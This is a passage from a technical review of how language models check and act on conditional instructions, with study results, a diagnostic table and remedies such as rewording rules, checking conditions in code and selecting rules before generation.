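| Swapped rule, 8 | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, 3 | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

Copying activations from the two swapped-rule prompts has opposite effects depending on whether the activations carry the result of the condition or the answer word. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, activations from layers 20 to 22 carried the result of the condition. Copying them from the swapped-rule prompt with an 8 never changed the base run's answer, while copying them from the one with a 3 changed it 97–100% of the time. From layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the activations carried the word. So the model determined whether the number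 was greater than 5 before it chose "dog" or "cat".

The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, and in six languages. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and language met a strict standard they had set in advance, and the other narrowly missed it. In Gemma 3 4B, the middle layers also carried the result of other conditions, such as whether a number was 2, 3, 5 or 7.

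They then looked for a similar component that chooses the answer. In each model, they found a pattern in the activations that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but it worked at most 1.3% of the time on a rule with "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, the "dog" and "cat" pattern also worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it seems specific to those two words. The researchers found no general-purpose component for taking the other branch, although a different search might find one.

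This supports treating the check and the action as separate steps, at least for a rule this simple. It also suggests that failures in open models could be diagnosed more directly, by reading from the middle layers whether the model had classified the condition as true before it answered.

The study can't explain failures, though, because the researchers discarded every item for which the model got any of the four prompts wrong. They also analysed a model in a given language only if its accuracy was at least 85%. Accuracy in the cases they report was 93–100%, which shows that simple, explicit conditions aren't hard in themselves, even for small models, although the worked examples probably helped. An itinerary is much longer than one word, and nobody knows whether a model evaluates the condition as cleanly before writing one.

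The middle layers might also have carried information about the number's size instead of the result of the check, because a large number always made the condition true in the main tests. The researchers give reasons to think otherwise, but they didn't copy activations between rules with different thresholds, which would settle the question. Under such rules, the same number can give different results. For instance, 6 is greater than 5 but not greater than 7.

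### Conditions that nearly hold

One possible reason models find real conditions harder to check than simple ones is that real inputs often fall close to the boundary. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) tested this using artificial rules, with 50 cases of each type. The six models with at least 3 billion parameters followed a rule with one code word in 94–100% of ordinary cases but only 72–82% of near misses. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did barely better than the smallest of the six.

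Most of these errors involved words like "velvetwood", which contains the code word "velvet". They may not be over-application, because a much smaller model that almost never applied any rule got at most 8% of these near misses right, and it should have done well if the correct response was usually to do nothing. The rule covers any note that mentions "velvet", and people could disagree about whether a note about velvetwood does, so some of the failures may come from a different reading of the condition.

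In a medical example from the same paper, the researchers asked models whether a patient required immediate care, by which they meant only patients who needed resuscitation. Five models with at least 3 billion parameters also answered yes for 72–100% of patients who were urgent but stable, which is a sensible reading of "immediate care". When the question explicitly excluded urgent patients, the models stopped answering yes for them and accuracy rose by 15–25 percentage points, which shows that the models could already tell the two groups apart.

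Another failure probably came from the kind of answer the models had to give, although it looks like a failed condition check. When the answer was true or false, three of the models followed the rules that required two code words 96–100% of the time. When they had to choose between three levels of urgency, they followed those rules only 34–48% of the time. The notes and the condition were the same in both cases, so the condition can't have been too hard. A developer can run the same kind of test by keeping the condition and replacing the action with something trivial, such as adding the word "abroad" to the end of the itinerary. If the model does that reliably but leaves out the visa rules, it is checking the condition correctly.

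### Exceptions to exceptions

Real conditions also come with exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission goes into orbit. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. An applicant therefore escapes the requirement if

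(age ≥ 60 and the mission is not orbital) or hours ≥ 1,000

The model only has to output whether the applicant is eligible, so there is hardly any action to get wrong. Almost every error must come from working out which conditions hold and how they combine.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. It wrongly rejected the other seven applicants, and when the researchers reran each of those cases ten times, it was wrong every time. One applicant was a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence. Simpson and colleagues think that models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as though it depended on age, like the exemption next to it. The same model made no mistakes on 43 cases about proving knowledge of English, where applicants can qualify in several ways. The difficulty therefore came more from exceptions that modify each other than from having several conditions.

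Another prompt included a warning about chains of exceptions and an instruction to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 applicants it should have rejected, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. It granted exemptions more often without getting better at identifying when they applied. A test with only eligible applicants would have made the new prompt look like an improvement.

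By April, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67 out of 68 under the same name and with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. In March, GPT-5.4 had been perfect on the spacecraft cases but missed two of 58 about construction insurance, including one where the project's value was exactly at a £500 million threshold. It got an otherwise identical claim for an £800 million project right. In April it made no mistakes on the insurance cases, including 16 new ones.

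Simpson and colleagues work for or with a company that makes a competing rule engine, and they wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing what models got wrong. Exceptions therefore cause trouble less often in ordinary use than the scores suggest. But the 70 identical errors show that a model can misread a chain of exceptions consistently, so taking the majority answer from several runs wouldn't have helped. The April results suggest that the strongest models have since become much better at chains of this length.

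A developer can find which part of a chain causes the error by removing the exceptions one at a time, starting with the last, and working out the correct answer again after each removal. If the model gets the 59-year-old pilot's application wrong only when the prompt also includes the exemption for people over 60, it is mixing up the two exemptions.

### Many requirements at once

Even if the visa rule is easy to check and carry out, a model may miss it when the prompt contains many other requirements. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by putting 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements in the prompt. When a prompt stated only one requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%.

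These averages cover all 60 requirements, of which 24 were conditional. Even if every miss in the one-requirement prompts fell on a conditional requirement, models would still have met those about 97% of the time. Some of these would be vacuous passes. But if the conditional requirements applied to 20% of inputs, models would have met them on about 84% of those inputs in the worst case, and probably more. So these models could usually both check the condition and carry out the action when the prompt contained only one requirement.

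Some of the drop came from conflicting requirements. For example, making a product description easy to skim conflicts with other instructions about its format. Scores for other requirements fell sharply for no obvious reason. In crowded prompts, Llama met the requirement to mention transport options 63.9 percentage points less often, and GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. Neither requirement is conditional. Overall, scores fell by more than 5 points for 37.5% of the requirements.

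Crowding therefore causes failures whether or not a requirement has a condition. This fits the results from AGENTIF's crowded prompts, where a large share of failures remained after Qi and colleagues deleted the condition. Crowding may well hurt conditional requirements more, since the model has an extra step it can skip, but Yang and colleagues don't report conditional requirements separately.

To test for crowding, a developer can put the failed requirement in a prompt by itself, with its condition intact. If the model now follows it, the developer can add back half of the other requirements at a time to see whether a particular one interferes or there are too many. Compliance with the failed requirement will drop suddenly if it conflicts with one other requirement, and gradually if crowding is the cause.

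### Whether reasoning first helps

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only tied with DeepSeek-V3 on AGENTIF's conditional requirements. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 35.6% on them, while Qwen3-32B from the same company scored 41.1% without reasoning. One would expect reasoning to help, because it gives a model a chance to work out explicitly whether a condition holds, and Qi and colleagues concluded that reasoning models generally did better on AGENTIF as a whole.

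On average, the six reasoning models met 38.3% of conditional requirements, only slightly more than the 37.7% met by the general-purpose models that didn't reason. The second average leaves out Mistral 7B, which was much weaker than the rest. The models differ in more than whether they reason, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from reasoning.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, made a more direct comparison by giving the same models the same tasks with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, although the strongest models often lost little. On ComplexBench, which includes instructions with branches, every model did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 69.8% to 67.0%, and DeepSeek-V3 only from 71.2% to 71.1%.

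The researchers then read more than 1,500 cases to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with formatting and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when models focused on planning the content and forgot a simple requirement such as a word limit, or when they added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. Models also gave less weight to the words of the requirements when they answered after reasoning. Li and colleagues think this may explain part of the drop, but they didn't show that it caused the failures.

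Most of these are failures of the action. So reasoning might improve the condition check but make the action worse, and the two effects might cancel out in a total score. That would explain why DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 tied, but neither study tests this explanation, because Li and colleagues don't report instructions with branches separately. Running the deletion test with reasoning on and off would show whether it is true. If reasoning helps the check, fewer of the remaining failures should disappear when the condition is deleted.

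Newer results are a little more favourable to reasoning when the task is a single decision. Simpson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 20 especially difficult insurance cases, and it got all 20 right with a low level of reasoning and 19 without any. They had earlier reported that less reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse at exceptions, but withdrew the claim when they couldn't reproduce it.

In the November 2026 tests of decision models, Qwen3.5-4B sorted patients by urgency, a task that resembles a condition check. It was right 95.0% of the time when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it often reached the limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, which lowered its overall accuracy to 63.7%. It was right in 99.4% of the cases it finished, but those may have been the easier ones.

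Because these studies measure such different things, a developer is better off testing the model with reasoning on and off, on their own inputs where the requirement applies and where it doesn't, than assuming that reasoning will help. With reasoning on, checking how often the model reaches its output limit is also useful, because an answer cut short can look like a missed requirement.

### From symptom to cause

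These tests work best on at least 20 failed cases, because a single case can change from fail to pass by luck. They also work best when a person has first confirmed that the judge was right about the condition.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds once the condition is deleted, but not when the rule is merely reworded | Failed condition check | Keep the rule and state in the input that the condition holds. The model should succeed again |
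| The model still fails without the condition | Failed action, or an overlooked rule | Make the action the only requirement in the prompt. If the model still fails, it can't do the action or doesn't understand it |
| The model follows the rule alone but not in the full prompt | Crowding or a conflict | Add the other requirements back in halves and see whether the score falls gradually or suddenly |
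| The model answers a direct question about the condition correctly but doesn't act on it | The model can check the condition but didn't, or the action failed | Replace the action with a trivial one. If the model still doesn't act, it probably isn't making the check |
| Ordinary cases are right and near misses are wrong | The model and the developer draw the boundary in different places | Spell out the boundary and rerun the same near misses |
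| The rule works until its exceptions have exceptions | The model combines the conditions wrongly | Remove the exceptions one at a time, starting with the last |
| The model acts when the condition is false | Failed condition check, or a habit | Delete the whole requirement. If the model still acts, it's a habit |
| The reasoning reaches the right decision and the answer doesn't follow it | Failed action | Put the decision in the prompt as a direct instruction. If the model still fails, the check isn't to blame |

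## Changing the prompt or the pipeline

Rewording a rule adds almost nothing to the cost of a request, while having a model judge every rule separately can add more than a hundred calls. It makes sense to start with the cheapest remedy that fits the fault:

| Diagnosed fault | Remedy | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| The model draws the boundary in the wrong place, or applies the rule everywhere | Reword the rule | Almost none |
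| The model follows the rule alone but not in a crowded prompt | Leave out requirements the model meets anyway | None |
| The model gets a calculation or a chain of exceptions wrong | Check the condition in code | Almost none if the facts are already in data fields |
| The model can check the condition but doesn't | Make it answer questions about each condition | A few hundred tokens |
| The model overlooks the rule among a hundred others | Select the rules before the model writes | Up to one short model call per rule |

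None of these changes helps if the model can't carry out the action even when it is the only instruction. The developer then has to ask for something simpler, switch to another model or train one.

### Reword the rule

A model that handles ordinary cases well but gets near misses wrong usually needs a more precise condition, one that a stranger could check by looking at the input. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, had a language model turn long guidance documents into rules and showed it examples of weak conditions paired with better ones. For Python code, "The code has import problems" became a check for wildcard imports, which bring in everything from another file without naming it. For Wikipedia articles, "The text is biased" became a check for sentences that state a judgement without attributing it to anyone.

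They also skipped this step for the rules on player transactions in the NBA, the American basketball league. This left in vague conditions such as "when the contract is sufficiently large", and the average number of rules that a model matched to each problem rose from 14 to 34. The vague conditions probably caused this increase, because that model was not given the rules' actions. The share of problems solved fell from 35.9% to 29.2%, although vaguer actions probably contributed to this drop.

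A rule should also cover what to do when the condition is false, and when the input doesn't show whether it is true. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its current Claude models, includes instructions for applications that may get questions about medicine doses. The instructions apply only when the user states that a child will be taking the medicine, and they exclude health professionals who ask as part of their job. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. If Claude can't find the product's label, it should give no dose from memory and refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic supplies different versions for different models, and one guards against over-application by adding that Claude should answer as it would for an adult when nobody mentions a child.

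The numbers requirement for product descriptions needs the same treatment. The original amounts to this:

> Numerical values must be accurate if mentioned at all.

A rewritten version might be:

> If the listing gives a size, weight, capacity or quantity, include it in the description with the same number and unit. If the listing gives none, do not state one. Digits in a product's name are not a measurement. For example, for "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres", write that it holds 1.7 litres. For "Linen scarf, Series 90", describe the scarf without giving a length.

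The condition now comes first and depends on the listing, so the model can't avoid the requirement by leaving out the capacity. The second sentence rules out a made-up length for the scarf. The scarf is also a near miss, because its listing contains digits that aren't measurements.

The new version is stricter because it makes the figures compulsory. A listing with 30 measurements would produce a tedious description, so a shop that sells such products might want to limit the rule to capacity and overall size. The shop should decide which measurements to include, a choice the original wording left to the model.

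Anthropic's guide also recommends giving the reason for an instruction, so that Claude can generalize from it. Its example explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A reason could help with conditions the developer hasn't fully worked out. If the prompt explains, alongside the visa rule, that airlines turn away passengers without the right documents, the model might also mention a transit visa for a stopover.

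Anthropic's advice on examples is mixed. The guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's output and recommends including ones that cover edge cases. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, a July 2026 blog post, reports that examples of how to use a tool narrow the range of approaches the newest models take. The post is about a coding agent and gives no figures. One example on each side of a boundary seems less risky than several of the same kind, but the kettle example could still lead the model to use the same phrase in every description. Running the test set with and without the examples would show whether they help.

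### Remove the capital letters

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so wording that stopped earlier models from neglecting a tool may make these models use it too often. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overuse, and recommends replacing blanket defaults with more targeted instructions.

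OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends reserving words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements that apply in every case, such as safety rules and mandatory output fields. For judgement calls, such as when to search or ask for clarification, it recommends decision rules. One of its sample prompts allows another search only in listed situations, for example when a required date is missing or the user asked for a comprehensive list. OpenAI also says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, which makes a careless "always" more harmful.

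The two companies can observe their models in far more applications than any outside researcher can, but their guides don't include figures on how often forceful wording causes over-application or how much softer wording reduces it. Anthropic's remark about capital letters concerns two models that are no longer its newest, and the company tells developers to recheck model-specific advice before using it with other models. Near misses are a good way to test the effect of capitals. If the model adds visa rules to a Hawaii itinerary when the instruction is in capitals but not when it is in plain wording, the capitals caused the mistake.

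The over-applied instruction may be outside the system prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is better at following long instructions but more sensitive to guidance in other files it can read, such as *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make the model stop work early. OpenAI recommends auditing these files and telling the model that the user's instructions take priority. It also suggests having the model name the file and quote the instruction whenever a skill makes it pause, which is an easy way to find a rule that applies too widely.

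Any rewording needs testing on inputs where the rule applies and on inputs where it doesn't. In the spacecraft test, the warning about chains of exceptions prevented a few wrongful rejections but caused far more wrongful approvals.

### Leave out what the model does anyway

The rewritten numbers requirement is several times longer than the original, and models follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt gets longer. One way to offset the added length is to remove requirements that the model meets without being told.

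Yang and colleagues automated this with a *prompt optimizer*, a program that tries different versions of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. They started with prompts that listed 19 requirements and ran them on Llama 3.3 70B. Two existing optimizers gave inconsistent results. OpenAI's optimizer rewrites a prompt without running it. It made the prompts two to four times longer, with an average gain of about one percentage point. COPRO tests its rewrites on sample inputs, and a model scores each output from 1 to 10 for how well it follows the prompt.

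The researchers' first optimizer, COPRO-R, works like COPRO but checks each requirement separately instead of using an overall score. This identifies which requirements a new version of the prompt fails. The prompts it produced put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped one.

Their Bayesian optimizer turns each requirement on or off without rewording anything. It tests a combination, then uses the scores so far to choose a promising one to try next. With 19 requirements there are more than 500,000 combinations, so it can test only a tiny fraction of them.

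| Average share of requirements met | Code explanation | Trip advice | Product descriptions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | – |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 2.2 points |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 5.8 points |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 3.8 points |

Yang and colleagues report that the Bayesian prompts used 41–45% fewer tokens, though the average lengths they give work out to 43–51% fewer. The model did slightly better with prompts about half as long. The gains varied a lot by task, and neither new optimizer gained a full point on trip advice.

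The Bayesian optimizer dropped 52.8% of requirements overall and 56.5% of global ones, which implies that it dropped about 47% of conditional ones. This fits the earlier finding that models guess global requirements more easily than conditional ones. But the optimizer may still have dropped too many conditional requirements, because its score counts a requirement as met whenever it doesn't apply.

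Suppose a requirement applies to 5% of inputs, and the model misses it every time when it is removed from the prompt. The requirement's score falls only from 100% to 95%, and the average over 20 requirements falls by 0.25 points. A small improvement elsewhere could outweigh that loss, so the optimizer could drop the visa rule and still raise the average score. To prevent this, a developer can score each conditional requirement only on inputs where it applies, and always keep in the prompt any rule whose omission would do serious harm.

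A developer can also prune a prompt by deleting one requirement at a time and rerunning the inputs it applies to. Anthropic reported in a July post that it had removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted instruction was to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some complex code. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code, which covers many situations without listing them. However, an evaluation can detect the loss of a rule only if it includes inputs to which that rule applies.

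### Check the condition in code

A program can check some conditions instead of the model. For example, if orders above a limit need flagging, the program can compare each total with the limit and add "Flag this order" to the prompt only when the total is higher. This prevents the model from getting the comparison wrong or applying the instruction to a small order.

In AGENTIF's deletion test, removing the condition fixed more than 30% of the failures. A perfect check of those conditions in code would fix about as many, but the other failures would remain.

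The facts that determine whether a requirement applies are often in free text, as when a traveller writes "a week in Hanoi, flying from Lyon". *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes 13 ways to combine language models with executable rules. In one, called Model as Sensor, the model proposes facts from the text, and the rules determine which to accept, for example by checking that the words the model quotes appear in the document. A trip advisor could use a model to identify the countries and a program to check whether there is more than one.

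Handschuh and colleagues also distinguish between a failed model call, a malformed reply, an unclear judgement and an unknown fact. This matters for the trip advisor because a request without a starting point shouldn't count as a domestic trip.

Code handles chains of exceptions especially well. The licence exemptions in the spacecraft law depend on three facts (age, type of mission and flight hours), and the rule for combining them fits on one line of code. If the model only has to find the facts and the code applies the rule, the model can't mix up the exemptions.

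A program will apply a badly chosen condition just as reliably as a good one. Réunion is part of France but lies outside the Schengen area, so a tourist with an ordinary Schengen visa may need another visa to fly there from Paris. A program that only checks whether the two airports are in different countries would not flag this, though a model might. Handschuh and colleagues, who combine models with their own rule engine, report that in some cases a model alone did as well or better.

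Code can also control the action. Anthropic offers standard instructions for agents that handle payments but warns that the text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never pay, Anthropic advises giving it no tool that can move money. For product descriptions, a script could send a person any draft containing a figure that isn't in the listing. It would sometimes flag a correct draft, such as one that converts 1.7 litres to 1,700 millilitres.

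### Make the model answer for each condition

A model may judge a condition correctly when asked about it directly but not act on it while doing the task. One remedy is to ask about the condition every time. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, did this in a customer-service system whose rules have the form "When X, then Y". For each rule, GPT-4o had to fill in a fixed set of fields:

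1. Repeat the condition.
2. Explain whether the conversation meets it, then answer true or false.
3. Repeat the action.
4. If the assistant has already carried out the action, decide whether to do it again.
5. Score from 1 to 10 how strongly the rule applies now.

Rules that score at least 6 become active, and a separate call writes the reply with those rules in its prompt. The question about repeating an action is included because a condition can stay true for many turns. For example, while a customer orders a pizza, the assistant should offer a two-for-one deal once, but it must not recommend pineapple at any point during the order.

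Karov and colleagues ran 87 test scenarios five times each and compared the set questions with free reasoning and with no reasoning. Some scenarios tested only whether the model chose the right rules, which nearly isolates the condition check. The others tested the whole process.

| | Choosing the rules | Whole process | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Free reasoning | 80.9% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
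| Set questions | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |

Most of the improvement in choosing rules came from having the model reason at all. The set questions added about 3 more points, or roughly four runs out of 110. Across all 87 scenarios, they beat free reasoning by the equivalent of fewer than four scenarios.

The comparison also gave the set questions an advantage. All three versions had the same worked examples in the prompt, but the examples showed the reasoning as well as the answer only in the version with set questions. The researchers tested only GPT-4o. They also have an interest in the result, because they work at Emcie, which develops Parlant, the open-source framework they used for the tests.

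The set questions used an average of 289 tokens when the model was choosing the rules, compared with 405 for free reasoning and 48 for a direct answer. They used 596 tokens when it was writing the reply, nearly twice as many as free reasoning. The method therefore seems best suited to checking conditions, where the answers can be short.

Newer models may gain less from this because they often reason before answering anyway. According to Anthropic's guide, a general instruction to think thoroughly often works better than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Making judge models give a verdict on every rule, as described earlier, had mixed results. Still, a true-or-false field for each important condition records whether the model thought the condition applied. If the field is true but the itinerary lacks the visa rules, the developer can see straight away that the model recognized the condition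 but didn't act on it.

For failed actions, a final check of the draft may help more. Karov and colleagues describe an optional step in which the model compares its reply with the requirements and tries again if the reply falls short. Anthropic's guide reports that asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria catches errors reliably. Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it already checks its work, so asking it to check again may waste time.

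### Select the rules before the model writes

When a prompt contains a hundred rules or more, it may be better to show the model only the few that apply. In a simple version of this, Anthropic moved Claude Code's detailed instructions for code review and verification into separate skills, which the model loads as needed. This keeps the prompt short, but the model still has to detect when a skill is relevant.

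With *retrieval*, the model that writes the answer no longer makes that decision. An ordinary retrieval system splits a document into passages, finds the ones most similar to the input, and adds them to the prompt. This works for finding facts, but similarity is a poor guide to whether a rule applies. If a Wikipedia sentence calls a group militant, the most similar passages in Wikipedia's neutrality policy are about political movements. But the editor needs the rule about stating disputed descriptions as fact, which may share hardly any words with the sentence.

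Sun, Xu and Li's alternative, Task-Aligned Retrieval, has three stages:

1. A model splits the document into rules with one condition and one action each, makes the conditions checkable and merges duplicates. This happens once, in advance.
2. For each new input, a model considers every rule separately and answers whether the input meets the condition. It doesn't see the action, which might otherwise influence its answer.
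3. The model that writes the output receives only the actions of the matching rules.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had reported for breaking the neutrality policy, which yielded about 120 rules. A language model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem:

| Sentences fixed, out of 107 | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 35 (32.7%) | 7 (6.5%) |
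| Best ordinary retrieval | 65 (60.8%) | 63 (58.9%) |
| All rules in the prompt | 68 (63.5%) | 67 (62.6%) |
| Task-Aligned Retrieval | 73 (68.2%) | 69 (64.5%) |

Giving the model rules made a large difference, but the way they were supplied changed the result by only a few sentences. With DeepSeek-V4, selecting rules fixed five more sentences than including them all. Even if selection had fixed those five and every sentence that including all the rules fixed, chance would produce such a one-sided split about 6% of the time. With Qwen3, the difference was two sentences, and the rewrites were less fluent with selected rules than with all of them.

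The evidence is better for the second stage, the separate question about each condition. Qwen3 fixed 58 sentences with rules chosen from the same collection by similarity, 11 fewer than with rules chosen by their conditions. Part of that gap may be due to the number of rules, since the matcher passed on about 33 per sentence and the similarity search 21. In another comparison, with DeepSeek-V4, asking whether a rule was relevant instead of whether the input met its condition led to more rules being selected and about five fewer sentences being fixed.

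The method added little for code style. DeepSeek-V4's programs scored 9.36 out of 10 with selected rules, 9.32 with all rules and 9.21 with the best ordinary retrieval. Style rules resemble the code they apply to, so retrieving them by similarity works reasonably well.

Selecting rules also had limited benefit on problems about NBA transactions. DeepSeek-V4 solved 69 of 156 problems with selected rules, 62 with all 195 rules and 67 with no rules. Compared with using no rules, selection raised the number solved from 33 to 40 on the 61 problems with one transaction, but lowered it on problems with two, where the model also had to work out how the rules interact.

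This approach takes a lot of computation. With 120 rules, each sentence needs 120 short model calls before the rewriting starts, although they can run at the same time. The approach would be hard to justify for a system prompt with a dozen requirements.

### What a wrong match costs

A matcher can be right most of the time and still pass on many rules that don't apply. Suppose there are 50 rules and each applies to 5% of inputs. On an average input, 2.5 rules apply and 47.5 don't. If the matcher classifies 95% of each group correctly, it passes on 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.375 rules that apply and 0.05 × 47.5 = 2.375 that don't, so half of the rules the writing model receives don't apply to its input.

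| Relevance rate of each rule | Matcher right when a rule doesn't apply | Right rules passed on | Wrong rules passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 99% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the matcher selects a rule by mistake and passes on only the action, such as "Mention visa rules", the writing model will put an unneeded visa warning into an itinerary for Lyon. Passing on the condition as well lets the model reject the rule, but the model then has to make the check that the matcher was supposed to take over.

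The matcher will also miss some rules, and the writing model can't follow a rule that isn't in its prompt. In the example with 50 rules, the matcher would miss at least one applicable rule on about 12% of inputs, assuming its errors are independent. It is therefore safer to keep the most important rules in every prompt, with their conditions, and use the matcher for the others. Checking some conditions in code also gives the matcher fewer chances to make a mistake.

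Models do apply retrieved rules outside their scope in practice. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, studied a system that sorts messages into safety categories. It has more than 105,000 short rules drawn from past cases, each with a description of when it may apply, and retrieves ten for each message. One message came from someone who had put their head on the desk and cried without anyone noticing. Without retrieved rules, the model treated this as ordinary sadness, but rules about mental-health risk could lead it to flag the message. Another rule could lead it to classify a question about whether a poor family background affects dating as discrimination. These errors occurred even though the prompt included an instruction to use the rules only when they were relevant.

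Retrieval still had large benefits. With Qwen3 8B, it raised the share of messages in exactly the right category from 46.7% to 82.1%, while a fixed summary of the most frequently retrieved rules reached 69.4%. But with retrieval, the model wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless messages, compared with 6.4% without any rules and 5.2% with the fixed summary. In a test with 566 harmless messages, those rates amount to about 40, 36 and 29 false alarms.

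Retrieval missed fewer risky messages than the summary did (1.2% against 5.3%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, so the better choice depends on how common risky messages are. If 1% of messages are risky, then in every 10,000 messages retrieval would catch about four more risky ones than the summary and wrongly flag about 190 more harmless ones.

Retrieving more rules doesn't always improve accuracy. Sun and Zhang found that accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved rule to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with 30. A developer can choose how many rules to retrieve by testing several values on labelled inputs. If the system uses a matcher that answers yes or no for each rule, the developer can also use these inputs to measure how often the matcher misses a rule that applies and how often it selects one that doesn't, before running the model that writes the output.

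## Training models on conditional instructions

Besides changing the prompt, a developer may be able to train the model on conditional instructions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several responses to an instruction, and a script or another model gives each one a score, called the *reward*. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Whether this teaches the model to handle conditions depends on what the instructions contain and what the reward measures.

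### Little practice with conditions

One explanation for missed conditional requirements is that models rarely have to decide during training whether a requirement applies. Four published descriptions of training fit this explanation, because none includes a step for making that decision. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a public set of 95,373 prompts, each with one to five requirements that a script can check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has 14,000 single-turn prompts with two to six requirements that the model must meet all at once. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines following an instruction as meeting every constraint in it, and *SEIF* (2026) rewards the share of constraints met.

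This kind of training doesn't seem to carry over to more complex instructions. In *LIFT*, training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a closely related set, raised its score on IFBench from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its score on ComplexBench, which includes instructions with branches, fell from 32.4% to 31.6%. This is weak evidence about conditional instructions, because the drop is small and ComplexBench also tests many other things. Companies also don't publish the training data for the leading commercial models, and that data may contain far more conditional instructions.

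A bigger problem is that the explanation seems to predict the wrong error. A model that has only seen requirements that always apply should learn to over-apply them, following each one even when its condition isn't met. AGENTIF found that models missed requirements that did apply, although it didn't test for over-application. To explain the misses, we have to assume that adding an "if" makes a familiar requirement harder to recognise or act on.

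The explanation fits better when a model remembers a user's preferences and has to leave some of them out. For example, a preference for jokes shouldn't be applied to a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models often apply preferences where they don't belong, and attributed this to a lack of training signals about when to leave them out.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) examines where models go wrong in applying preferences. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out 99% of the preferences that didn't apply when it was asked only to judge whether each one did. When it wrote the response, the same preferences leaked in heavily, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10. Telling a model that it would also have to write an answer shifted its decisions towards applying preferences, though it could still largely distinguish those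 that applied from those that didn't. The researchers reduced the leakage without training by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score for "apply".

So these models could check the condition but leaned towards applying the preference when writing. Training that rewards only applying a requirement might have caused that bias, so the result doesn't refute the explanation. But it suggests that models need practice in both checking the condition and acting on the result of the check.

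To test directly whether models miss conditional requirements because they lack practice, researchers could train two copies of one model on instructions that ask for the same actions. One copy's instructions would require each action only when the input meets a condition, which half the inputs would, and the other's would require it for every input. If lack of practice is the cause, the first copy should miss fewer new conditional requirements without applying them to inputs that don't meet the condition. Its advantage should be much smaller on requirements that apply to every input.

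### How LsrIF builds and scores an instruction

LsrIF, a training method from January 2026, gives models this kind of practice. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, describe the following process:

1. GPT-4.1 takes an ordinary instruction with its input and selects compatible requirements to add.
2. It arranges them in a tree. *Parallel* requirements apply together, *sequential* ones apply in order, and a *conditional* structure has a condition with one branch for "true" and another for "false". A branch can contain further structures.
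3. It writes the whole tree out as a normal instruction.
4. The model in training writes five responses.
5. Scripts check mechanical requirements such as length, and a small judge model checks others, such as tone.
6. A formula combines the results into one reward per response, and training favours the responses that beat the average of the five.

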